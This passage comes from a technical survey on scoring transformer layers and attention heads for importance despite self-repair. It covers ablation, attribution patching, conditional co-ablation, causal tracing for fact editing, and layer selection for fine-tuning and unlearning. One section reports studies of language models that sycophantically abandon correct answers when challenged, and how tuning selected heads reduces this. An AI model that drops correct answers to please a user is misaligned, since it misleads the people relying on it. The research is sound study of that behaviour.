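Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied this idea to single neurons in *Neuron Shapley*. An exact calculation for 32 layers needs all 4.3 billion subsets, so researchers have to sample. Sampling a thousand random orders takes 32,000 runs, or about an hour and a half at the speed Gong and colleagues measured.

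Single ablations tend to give redundant components no credit. Shapley values correct this, but they also give B a score of 1 although it writes nothing in the intact model. Many of the runs they average lack half the layers or more, and a transformer in that state may be unable to do the task at all. Shapley values are therefore a poor description of how the intact model works. They also give only one number per layer, which doesn't show which layers can replace each other.

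### Gradients corrected for self-repair

Gradient methods avoid ablating components one by one. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates every component's patching effect from one forward and one backward pass by multiplying the change in each component's output by the gradient of the output measure. The estimate can be close to zero for an important component if the response of later layers cancels the component's direct effect.

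Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) designed AtP* to reduce such errors. One of its corrections, GradDrop, runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's own computation while leaving the residual stream open. Averaging the absolute values of the results makes a single cancelling layer less likely to hide a component.

Gong and colleagues tested how well scores computed on the intact model find the IOI backups. GradDrop, a gradient-based score, reached only 0.665, compared with 0.650 for plain AtP. The small gain is unsurprising, because GradDrop still measures the intact model, where the backups do little.

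*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes GIM, a modified form of backpropagation that addresses another source of cancellation. Attention weights always sum to one, so if two tokens carry the same information, reducing the attention to one moves weight to the other. The head's output hardly changes, and both tokens can look unimportant. GIM adjusts the gradients to allow for this. Gong and colleagues did not include GIM in their comparison, so whether it can find the IOI backups remains an open question.

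### Conditional co-ablation

A researcher can find a backup component by removing the component it replaces and checking which other components become more important. Gong and colleagues turn this into a score called conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$ of components known to matter, then ablates every other component $u$ once with $S$ present and once with $S$ removed.

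Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model and $z_M$ the logits after ablating a set $M$. The two effects of $u$ are

$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$$

Each is a vector with one entry per vocabulary token. To reduce such a vector $v$ to a single size, the method takes its variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities $p_i$:

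$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{prompts}} \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and this measure gives such a change a size of zero. The score is the growth in size:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

The invented model has only one logit, so the squared effect can stand in for $\mathcal{E}$. With A as the primary set, the scores are:

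| Component | Effect with A present | Effect with A removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Eraser | −1 | 0 | −1 |

B scores highest. C scores zero because it matters equally in both states, and the eraser scores below zero because it has nothing left to erase. The measure squares the effects and so ignores their direction, which means that a component that starts to harm the answer once $S$ is gone would also score high.

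#### Why two measurements capture every interaction

The conditional effect $\delta_{u|S}$ is the joint effect of $S$ and $u$ together minus the joint effect of $S$. Both joint effects are sums of single effects and interaction terms, and every term that does not involve $u$ cancels. For a primary set of two components, $s_1$ and $s_2$, what remains is

$$\delta_{u|S} = \delta_u + I_{u,s_1} + I_{u,s_2} + I_{u,s_1,s_2}$$

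Subtracting $\delta_u$ leaves the sum of all interactions between $u$ and the primary set, whatever the size of the groups. Gong and colleagues prove this for primary sets of any size in their Proposition 2.

The procedure takes $2n + 2$ runs for $n$ candidates, regardless of the size of $S$. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, that is 284 runs. Measuring only the pairwise interactions with the three name movers takes twice as many. On Llama 3.1 8B, the full procedure took six minutes for all heads.

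The proposition is exact, but it only concerns the sum of the interactions. Interactions of opposite sign can cancel, and we cannot tell from the sum which member of $S$ a candidate replaces. We also need experiments, not just the proof, to establish whether components with high scores really are backups.

#### How well it finds the known backups

With the three name movers as the primary set, Gong and colleagues put conditional co-ablation through the same test as the intact-model scores. AUC is the usual name for the probability of ranking a backup above another head:

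| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AtP* with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of the ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Growth between the two states | 0.941 |
| AtP | Growth between the two states | 0.911 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Growth between the two states | 0.938 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement comes from taking the difference between the two states. Plain AtP does nearly as well as ablation when the researcher takes this difference, and it needs only two forward and two backward passes.

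The last row weakens the main comparison of 0.941 with 0.665. Co-activation measures how closely the size of a head's output follows that of the name movers across prompts, without any ablation. It shows that the intact model contained more information about these backups than the 0.665 suggests. This is consistent with the proof that a perfectly dormant backup can look irrelevant, because that proof covers scores computed for each component separately.

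A ranking with a high AUC can also have errors near the top. Four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups, as were about six of the top 20. Some of the others may be undocumented backups.

The method's accuracy depends heavily on the primary set. One correct name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74. When the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads, matched for damage and depth, the average AUC fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The method can therefore work with an incomplete primary set but not with a wrong one, and it provides no way to find the right set.

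#### The freezing and completion tests

Two further tests examined whether the eight highest-scoring heads carry out the repair. In the first, Gong and colleagues repeated their freezing experiment with these heads. The logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. However, it fell by 1.36 when they froze the eight heads chosen by AtP*, none of which was a documented backup. A large fall therefore shows that the frozen heads matter in the damaged model, but not that they carry out the repair.

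The completion test compared a partial circuit with the full model. The researchers removed the name movers from each and measured the difference between the two responses. The gap was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, and adding the eight chosen heads reduced it to 0.24. Adding random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50, and the documented circuit had a gap of 0.30. A cruder score again did better. Adding heads chosen only for their large effect after the removal reduced the gap to 0.18, even though just one of them was a documented backup.

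Evidence beyond these backups is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests with four kinds of primary set, froze each candidate in turn, and compared the repair it carried with its score. The rank correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only +0.123. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, and close to zero for heads that detect a repeated token. These correlations are too weak for the score to rank individual components reliably.

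Another test removed the main induction heads from eight other models, together with ten more heads chosen by each method. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random heads in all eight models, and 6.7 times as much when averaged over model families. Heads chosen by AtP* in the intact model did 6.9 times as much damage as random heads, so conditional co-ablation did not show the large advantage over intact-model scores that it had in the IOI task.

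The main experiments all used attention heads, but the method could also be useful for whole layers. For example, an engineer who has chosen eight of 32 layers could remove them together and rescore the other 24, which takes 50 runs in total. However, removing eight layers might disable the model, and the scores would then mean little.

### Searching for a whole set at once

Conditional co-ablation starts from a known set. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for the set itself. They give each of $N$ components a switch $m_i$, where 1 means replacing the component's value with its value on an altered prompt, and look for the $k$ switches with the largest joint effect $\ell$:

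$$\max_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \ell(m) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i m_i \le k$$

Testing every combination is impossible for large models, so they let each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which blends the normal and the replacement value. Gradient descent then minimises

$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

The first penalty turns switches off, and the second pushes them towards 0 or 1. The algorithm gradually strengthens both penalties and stops when no more than $k$ switches are above 0.5.

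One experiment looked for attention heads that affect gender bias in GPT-2 medium. The altered prompt swapped a pronoun, and $\ell$ was the relative change in the odds of an anti-stereotypical continuation. With 10% of the heads selected, the results were:

| Method | Joint effect | Run time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 7.2 |
| Highest single scores | 0.191 | 2.8 |
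| Greedy search, adding one head at a time | 0.208 | 357 |
| Soft switches | 0.203 | 1.6 |

The run times also cover larger selections, up to 40% of the heads. Soft switches came close to the greedy search in a fraction of the time. But joint search made little difference here, since selecting the heads with the highest single scores already achieved 92% of the greedy result.

It mattered much more in Llama 3.2 1B. On the same task, increasing the selection from 10% to 40% of heads lowered the joint effect of the highest single scorers from 0.450 to 0.366, so the additional heads offset part of the first ones' effect. Heads selected with soft switches had a smaller joint effect at 10% (0.366) but a much larger one at 40% (2.449). Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a mixture of single heads and whole MLPs in LLaMA-13B, which shows that the method can handle components as large as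 half a layer.

The search corrects the error of adding up single scores, but the set it returns doesn't show what each component in it does. A backup enters the set only if there is room for both it and the component it replaces. Gradient descent may also miss the best set, and the penalties need tuning for each problem.

All these methods work on a trained model. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) instead proposes changing the training so that layers become less redundant, but this doesn't help an engineer who has to score an existing model.

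### A procedure for scoring layers

The methods can be combined at a modest cost. Most of the evidence for them comes from attention heads, so the procedure below is a reasonable extension to layers rather than a tested recipe. To score a 32-layer model, an engineer could:

1. Choose a logit difference as the output measure and prepare pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Set half of them aside.
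2. Run the model on both prompts of each pair, and save every layer's output and the normalisation factors (2 runs).
3. Noise and denoise each layer (64 runs). For layers that write at the last token, calculate the direct contribution from the saved outputs.
4. Noise every pair of layers and subtract the two single scores from the joint effect (496 runs).
5. Where a pair has a large positive interaction, noise the earlier layer again with the later one frozen at its clean output. If the logit difference falls further, the later layer was compensating.
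6. Group layers that back each other up, along with neighbours whose scores are too close to separate. Score each group by noising all its layers together.
7. Remove the highest-scoring group and rescore the remaining layers to look for backups that no pair revealed.
8. Repeat the scoring on the prompts set aside, and keep only the differences that appear in both halves.

Steps 2 to 4 require 562 runs, which take under two minutes for 48 short prompts at the speed measured on Llama 3.1 8B. Scoring attention layers and MLPs separately raises the number of pairs from 496 to 2,016 and the time to about six minutes.

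The engineer can use the single-layer ranking as it stands if the interactions are small compared with the single-layer scores and if noising and denoising give similar rankings. If several layers compensate for one another, the joint score of the group is more reliable than any ranking of its members.

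## Do high-scoring layers make better targets for fine-tuning?

Even an accurate ranking only describes what each layer does in the current model, whereas an engineer who fine-tunes a model wants to know which layers to change. The argument for training only the top-scoring layers has three premises:

- The score finds the layers that compute the behaviour.
- Training those layers changes the behaviour better than training other layers would.
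- Training a few layers costs less, or harms the model's other abilities less, than training all of them.

*LLM-VA* (2026), a method for correcting models that refuse harmless requests or accept harmful ones, gives the usual rationale that changing irrelevant layers wastes capacity and may make the model less useful.

Self-repair can cause ablation to rank a layer too low or miss it altogether, as happened with layers A and B in the invented model, so the score may not identify the right layers to fine-tune.

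High-scoring layers may not be the best ones to train, even if the scores measure causal importance perfectly, because all layers write to the same residual stream. Suppose the engineer wants the invented model to stop giving its answer. Layer N always writes zero, so every method gives it a score of zero. But if training makes N write $-1.25u$ and the other layers do not respond, the logit falls from 5 to 0 without any change to A or C. Experiments would be needed to show whether real layers are this flexible.

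The compute saved by training only some layers depends mainly on how many parameters the engineer trains, not on which ones. Training fewer layers might also have helped regardless of which layers were chosen, so a comparison with full fine-tuning, or with LoRA in all layers, cannot show on its own that the high-scoring layers were the right choice. To test whether the choice mattered, researchers have to train random or low-scoring layers with the same number of parameters.

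### Editing facts where causal tracing finds them

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing identifies good layers for changing what a model says about a fact. Meng and colleagues had used their tracing results to choose the layer for ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Hase and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 Counterfact statements that the model could complete correctly. For each fact, they

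1. restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and recorded the share of the lost probability that came back, taking the highest value over all tokens;
2. edited the fact separately at nine layers, from layer 1 to layer 28, including ROME's default, layer 6;
3. measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new, false answer.

If $p$ is the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p^*$ the probability after it, their measure of success is

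$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p^* - p}{1 - p}$$

An edit score of 1 means the model gives the new answer with certainty. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing were a useful guide, the correlation at layer 6 would be positive, because facts with a large tracing effect there would be easier to edit at that layer.

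Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to all the edits together. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages make the choice of layer look more important than it was. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects failed edits at layer 28. Because scores at the other layers were nearly perfect, there was also little variation for the tracing effect to predict. Tracing did not do much better when the researchers tested the edits on paraphrased prompts, where there was more variation to explain. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in that test, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

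ROME's success at so many layers is evidence that a fact need not be edited where tracing locates it. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. Some peaks were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, but editing these facts in the usual range still worked.

#### Other kinds of edit

Tracing measures how the model recovers a fact it already knows, so writing a new fact might be the wrong task to compare it with. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems and three other methods. MEMIT spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers (five here). Constrained fine-tuning, the method closest to ordinary fine-tuning, uses gradient descent on one layer or on five adjacent layers and limits how much each weight can change.

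In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the layer explains. The second is the percentage that the layer and the tracing effect explain together.

| Goal of the edit | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a new, false answer | 75.6 → 75.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 | 94.7 → 94.8 | 67.7 → 67.8 |
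| Give the answer that the model gave when noise hid the subject | 6.7 → 6.7 | 75.1 → 75.2 | 29.4 → 31.0 | 21.2 → 21.8 |
| Make the true answer less likely | 64.3 → 64.6 | 69.8 → 70.0 | 85.7 → 85.8 | 92.5 → 92.5 |
| Make the true answer more likely | 38.3 → 39.3 | 42.4 → 43.6 | 88.0 → 88.0 | 90.5 → 90.6 |
| Give the true answer although noise hides the subject | 69.7 → 72.4 | 63.4 → 66.6 | 42.2 → 42.5 | 34.5 → 35.4 |

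Tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Knowing where a fact appears to be stored helped little, even with erasing or reinforcing it. The largest gains came from fine-tuning in the bottom row, where the edit has the same input and goal as causal tracing. Hase and colleagues attribute these gains to the noisy input, because changing the target answer or the direction of the edit made little difference in the other rows. Even in this case, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

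To test whether tracing fails because every layer holds part of each fact, the researchers looked at the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects, where at most three other layers reached half of the peak. Among these facts, tracing added 0.2 points for ROME. They also found no useful relation in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, or when they scored layers by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

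Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, but not where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer can then override information from several others, as N does in the invented model. They acknowledge that this is puzzling, because layers are not interchangeable in general, and transformers usually work badly if someone swaps them.

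The experiment covers short factual prompts, two models of up to 6 billion parameters, and edits to one fact at a time. It tests whether the tracing result for each fact predicts how well that fact can be edited, but an engineer who fine-tunes on a whole dataset usually picks one set of layers for all examples. A score could still be useful for that choice if it identified good layers on average.

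### Average scores in masked diffusion models

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) tested the averages directly on two masked diffusion models, LLaDA with 8 billion parameters and Dream with 7 billion. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank.

One study used an adapted version of MEMIT to edit 500 facts in windows of four neighbouring layers, moving the window through the whole model. The rank correlation between a window's average tracing effect and the share of edits that succeeded there was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

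In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, but editing still worked well across a much wider range. Tracing therefore identified a region where edits work, but its scores were misleadingly low for many other layers where edits also worked. The 0.98 for LLaDA is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring windows share three of their four layers, which makes both curves smooth and the windows far from independent.

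Park and Jo also scored Dream's MLPs by zeroing ten neighbouring layers at a time and by multiplying activations by gradients. Both rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the tracing results. All three methods gave similar results for which layers the model uses to recall facts, but they predicted only weakly where edits succeed.

The best token position for editing can also differ from the one with the largest tracing effect. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the tracing effect was largest at the first subject token, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token. Park and Jo chose the layers for their main experiments by trying every window rather than relying on tracing.

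A good location was also not enough for a successful edit. LLaDA learned 92% of new one-token answers but only 27% of four-token answers. Park and Jo raised the four-token rate to 73% at the same layers by including partly filled-in answers when they calculated the edit. The problem in this case was the training objective, which ranking the layers would not have revealed.

### Tuning the heads behind sycophancy

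Selecting by score has worked better in experiments on attention heads. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, a sycophancy study mentioned earlier, includes a random control of equal size. Its researchers asked a model a question, challenged the answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and recorded whether the model apologised and whether it abandoned a correct answer.

One study scored each head by its direct effect, replacing the head's output with its output on a prompt where the user agrees. It then fine-tuned only the 64 highest-scoring heads of Llama-2-13B, about 4% of the total.

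| Parts trained | Stands by its answer (%) | Keeps a correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 18.9 |
| Whole model | 61.6 | 84.1 |
| LoRA throughout the model | 70.0 | 79.7 |
| Top 16 heads | 55.2 | 69.0 |
| Top 32 heads | 70.2 | 76.8 |
| Top 64 heads | 71.9 | 86.7 |
| 64 random heads, average of five draws | 60.1 ± 7.4 | 74.1 ± 4.7 |

The chosen heads did better than random ones on both measures, so the score contained useful information about where to train. But random heads achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. The random heads did better than the top 16 heads and slightly worse than the top 32, which suggests that using the score roughly halved the number of heads needed, at least in this range. The comparison does not include low-scoring heads, so we can't tell from it whether any heads were bad targets.

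The study also reports that training only the selected heads had fewer side effects than full fine-tuning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 33.9% to 25.3% after full fine-tuning but rose to 35.5% after training the top 64 heads. LoRA throughout the model raised it to 37.9%, so the result does not show that choosing the right heads protected the model's other abilities. Limiting the size or form of the update may be enough. On the sycophancy questions, the model's first answers were slightly more accurate after training random heads (49.5%) than after training the selected heads (47.0%).

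Not every high-scoring component was a good target. When the researchers also trained the MLP with the largest direct effect, the model kept its answers more often (75.8%), but the accuracy of its first answers fell to 43.6%. An MLP has many functions, and an update that reduces sycophancy can disrupt its other functions.

The improvement also carried over poorly to a different test of sycophancy, in which the model gives opinions after learning what the user thinks. The untuned model agreed with the user 83.5% of the time. Training the chosen heads lowered this to 81.3%, and training the whole model lowered it to 80.7%. The heads that control apologies may not be the ones that control agreement on opinions, or the training examples may have been too narrow for either method.

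### Where training changes a model

Some researchers look for good targets by comparing a model before and after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.2 1B with the version trained to follow instructions, using 80 prompts that each had one response human raters preferred and one they rejected. Chaudhury inserted the trained model's hidden states into the base model one layer at a time and measured how much this shifted the base model toward the preferred response. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers.

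Chaudhury also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, to predict the size of this effect from how far apart the two models' activations were at each of the 16 layers. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as further evidence that alignment depends on a few middle layers.

The evidence for a single important layer is weak. Inserting the hidden state at layer 8 also transfers the changes made by earlier layers. LASSO tends to keep one of several closely correlated predictors and drop the others, and activation distances at neighbouring layers are likely to be correlated. The coefficient was also negative (−0.18), so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. This is hard to reconcile with changes at this layer producing the improvement.

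More importantly, the main experiments compare two finished models and do not train selected layers, so they have no control that trains random or low-scoring layers. Even if full training makes its most influential changes in the middle layers, training with those layers frozen might still achieve the same result by changing other layers.

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence that the choice of layers can matter. In seven tasks, where the new data differed from the original training data in one of three ways, training a suitable subset of layers matched or outperformed common approaches to fine-tuning. The best subset depended on the kind of difference. When the new images were corrupted, for example, training only the first few layers worked best, although engineers commonly train the last few.

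Lee and colleagues suggest that training more parameters on a small dataset makes a model lose useful information from pretraining. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, training only the first layer of a two-layer network can work better than training both. Their results support fine-tuning only some layers, but not choosing those layers by ablation score. If the best layers depend on how the new data differ from the old, a score that measures only the model's behaviour on the old data cannot identify them reliably.

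### Choosing layers by gradient

The gradient of the training loss answers a question closer to the engineer's. If $g_l$ is the gradient with respect to the weights of layer $l$, a small step of gradient descent on that layer alone, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx -\eta\,\lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

Tuning a layer with a large gradient norm therefore gives the fastest initial improvement. Calculating the norm also uses the answers in the training data, whereas the score that Zuo, Huang and Wang use depends only on the untuned model's predictions. *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (2025) trains models to recognise why a writer revised a text, and selects all layers whose gradient norm exceeds a threshold.

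*AdaGradSelect* (Kumar, Gupta and Chawla, 2025) updates its choice of which blocks to fine-tune throughout training (a block is usually one transformer layer). During the first pass through the data, it sometimes picks the blocks with the largest gradients and sometimes draws blocks at random, favouring those it has picked often before. The share of gradient-based choices shrinks over time, and later passes use only the random draws.

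The paper compares the method with full fine-tuning and LoRA on three small models. The figures below are GSM8K accuracies, with 30% of the blocks trained at each step.

| Model | AdaGradSelect | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 52.4 | 50.4 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 85.4 | 83.2 | 85.4 |

AdaGradSelect matched full fine-tuning here while training about 12% faster and using 35% less GPU memory. It did less well on MATH, a harder set of problems, where it scored 31.6% with the Llama model, compared with 33.1% for full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of about a point are weak evidence either way.

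The experiments also did not include blocks chosen entirely at random. Training a different random 30% of blocks at each step would save a similar amount of memory and might reach similar accuracy. The results show that training some of the blocks at a time can be enough, but they do not show that large gradients identify the right blocks to train.

A large gradient also doesn't measure side effects. Kumar and colleagues found that gradient-based selection mostly updated the first layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B. *ADEPT* (2025), a method for continuing a model's pretraining on new material, reports that lower layers also score highest under zero ablation in four models. But it expands the model in its deep, low-scoring layers, because lower layers handle general features of language that the rest of the model depends on. By this reasoning, a high score is a reason to leave a layer alone. The right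 interpretation may depend on what the score measures. Changing a high-scoring layer could be a good way to reduce sycophancy if the layer matters only for sycophancy, but it could be risky if the layer matters for all text.

### Does self-repair explain the failures?

None of these experiments isolates self-repair as the reason a score fails to identify good targets, and several suggest other causes. Hase and colleagues mainly used causal tracing, which is less likely than ablation to miss redundant components, but its scores still failed to predict where edits would succeed. Self-repair could have made their zeroing scores less accurate for individual facts, since the amount of self-repair varies between prompts, but they did not measure it. Because ROME worked at almost every layer, there was also little variation in edit success for even a perfect importance score to predict.

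The results for Dream suggest the same conclusion. The ranking from zeroing was almost identical to the one Park and Jo obtained by restoring outputs, whereas the two should have differed if backups had strongly distorted the zeroing ranking. However, this comparison cannot rule out erasure, which lowers both kinds of score.

The favourable result for sycophancy does not isolate the effect of self-repair either. The researchers scored heads by their direct effects, which later components cannot reduce, but they did not train a second set of heads chosen by ordinary ablation. Testing whether self-repair leads engineers to train the wrong layers would require at least four groups of layers with equal numbers of parameters: the top layers by ablation score, the top layers by a score corrected for compensation, random layers and low-scoring layers. If the corrected score led to better models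 than the ablation score, and the two selections differed mainly in layers with strong compensation, self-repair would be the likely cause.

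## How does self-repair act on an update confined to a few layers?

When an engineer trains one layer and freezes every layer after it, the frozen layers still compute their outputs from the residual stream. They produce the same outputs from a given stream whether an ablation or a weight update altered it. Layers that compensate when an ablation weakens the trained layer's output should therefore also compensate when an update weakens it in the same way.

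Training differs from ablation in how it deals with that response. An ablation sets the layer's output to a chosen value and leaves the result as it is. Training calculates the gradient of the loss through the frozen layers and keeps adjusting the weights while the loss falls. If $a$ is the trained layer's output, $\theta$ its weights and $Y$ the logit, then

$$\frac{dY}{d\theta} = \frac{dY}{da}\,\frac{da}{d\theta}$$

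The term $dY/da$ includes the layer's direct effect and the responses of later layers. If those responses compensate for changes in $a$, the term can be small, but training can still reach its target by making a larger change to $a$.

### Pushing against a backup

In the invented model, A adds 4 to the logit and C adds 2. The eraser subtracts a quarter of what A writes, which brings the logit to 5, and B makes up half of any shortfall in A. The table shows what happens when the engineer changes only A, only C, or both, with everything else frozen.

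| Update | A | B | Eraser | C | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| A writes 1 less | 3 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 2 | 4.75 |
| A writes 1 more | 5 | 0 | −1.25 | 2 | 5.75 |
| C writes 1 less | 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| A falls until the logit is 0 | −16 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C falls until the logit is 0 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| A and C both write 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Lowering A's output by 1 lowers the logit by only 0.25, because B and the eraser restore the other 0.75. Lowering C's output by 1 lowers the logit by the full 1. Bringing the logit to 0 therefore requires lowering A's output by 20 but C's by only 5. Silencing both layers leaves a logit of 2, which comes entirely from the backup.

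A writes more than any other component, so its noising score of 1 is a misleading measure of what it computes. The score does accurately reflect how little an engineer gains by weakening A.

If the engineer trains both layers, plain gradient descent mostly changes C. If we treat the two layers' outputs as the trainable quantities, A's gradient is a quarter of C's, so A moves a quarter as far. When the logit reaches 0, C has fallen by 4.7 and A by 1.2. The split depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, rescales gradients. If it moved both outputs equally fast, each would fall by 4.

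In the first case, A still writes 2.8, most of its original output, and C's negative output offsets it. This correction may fail on some prompts. If only C is trained, and a differently worded prompt activates A but not C, the logit on that prompt would be 3, even though it is 0 on the training prompts.

### Strengthening and removal need different scores

Raising A's output by 1 adds 0.75 to the logit, three times the effect of lowering it by 1. The eraser partly offsets both changes, but the backup responds only to a shortfall. As a result, the best layer to change depends on the direction of the change.

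Suppose an update scales one layer's output up or down by 10%:

| Layer | Effect of 10% more | Denoising score | Effect of 10% less | Noising score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | 3 | −0.1 | 1 |
| C | +0.2 | 2 | −0.2 | 2 |

Each effect is a tenth of the corresponding score. The denoising score correctly ranks A first for strengthening the behaviour, and the noising score correctly ranks C first for weakening it.

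Several small reductions may leave a backup that can produce the behaviour alone, so an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour completely needs a joint score that also reveals the backup.

Real models may respond more symmetrically to strengthening and weakening. Ahmad and colleagues weakened and reversed a signal with doses from the normal value of 1 down to −7, but tested none above 1. If their straight line continued above 1, a counterweight would cancel the same share of an increase in the signal as it restores of a decrease. It would act like the eraser and would not favour either score. Only components that respond mainly to a shortfall, as B does, would make strengthening easier than weakening.

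### Where the invented model is too simple

The figure of 20 for the change in A holds only if B, the backup, can compensate without limit. When the logit reaches 0, B writes 10, five times as much as when A is silent. But the components that Ahmad and colleagues measured levelled off once the signal had fully reversed. If B could never write more than 2, a change of 9.3 in A would be enough to bring the logit to 0.

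A small update may also stay within the range where later components respond roughly in proportion to the change. Compensation then reduces the update's effect by a nearly constant factor, and training for longer or at a higher learning rate can offset this. In light fine-tuning, self-repair might therefore be more likely to slow training than to make it fail. The larger change needed to offset it could still cause more side effects.

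Neither score predicts what a layer could learn to do. An update that trains layer N to cancel the answer can avoid triggering the backup, because A's output stays intact.

The engineer may also train the backup, B. Suppose B's output is $w\max(0, u-P)$, where $u$ is the prompt signal, $P$ is what A writes and $w$ is a trainable weight that starts at 0.5. The logit's gradient with respect to $w$ is $\max(0, u-P)$, which is zero as long as A supplies its full output. Unfreezing B therefore has no effect until A has weakened, and B's weight never changes if training removes the answer through C alone. The engineer could silence A during part of the training so that B's weight also receives a gradient.

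### Knowledge that survives localized unlearning

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without damaging the rest. It is a useful test of localized removal because researchers can check whether the knowledge reappears when they change the question or train the model again.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing which components to train. Two chose components by their effect on the output, measured by causal tracing or attribution patching. A third chose the MLPs that look up facts about a subject. To find these MLPs for athletes, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal states, and chose the early layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, such as layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B.

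The researchers then trained the model to forget which athletes play basketball. The three selections and a random one had the same number of trainable parameters. The table gives the percentage of basketball players for whom the model still chose the right sport.

| Parts trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
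| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |

The attribution-patching row is the clearest example of hidden knowledge. The model never gave the right answer to the original prompt, but it still picked basketball in more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs removed the knowledge in both formats. The random row is weak evidence about location because the model barely unlearned the original prompt. Guo and colleagues did not tune its learning rate separately, which may be why.

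In another task, they taught the models wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the true answers for half of these athletes. When the wrong answers had been taught by updating only components chosen by causal tracing, retraining recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy on the other half, compared with about 20% when only the lookup MLPs had been updated. Updating the whole model or random components gave results close to those for the lookup MLPs. The experiment is therefore better evidence against choosing components by causal tracing than for choosing the lookup MLPs.

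Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to where the fact enters the residual stream. The methods based on output effects mainly selected later components that turn the stored fact into an answer. Early MLPs still looked up the sport, and probes could read it from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. Another component could then extract it for a different question.

This survival need not involve self-repair. Frozen layers before the trained ones receive the same input as before the update, so their output cannot change. To establish self-repair, the researchers would have to show that frozen components after the trained layers contribute more to the original answer than they did before the update, which they did not test.

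#### Does the update have to reach the weights that store the knowledge?

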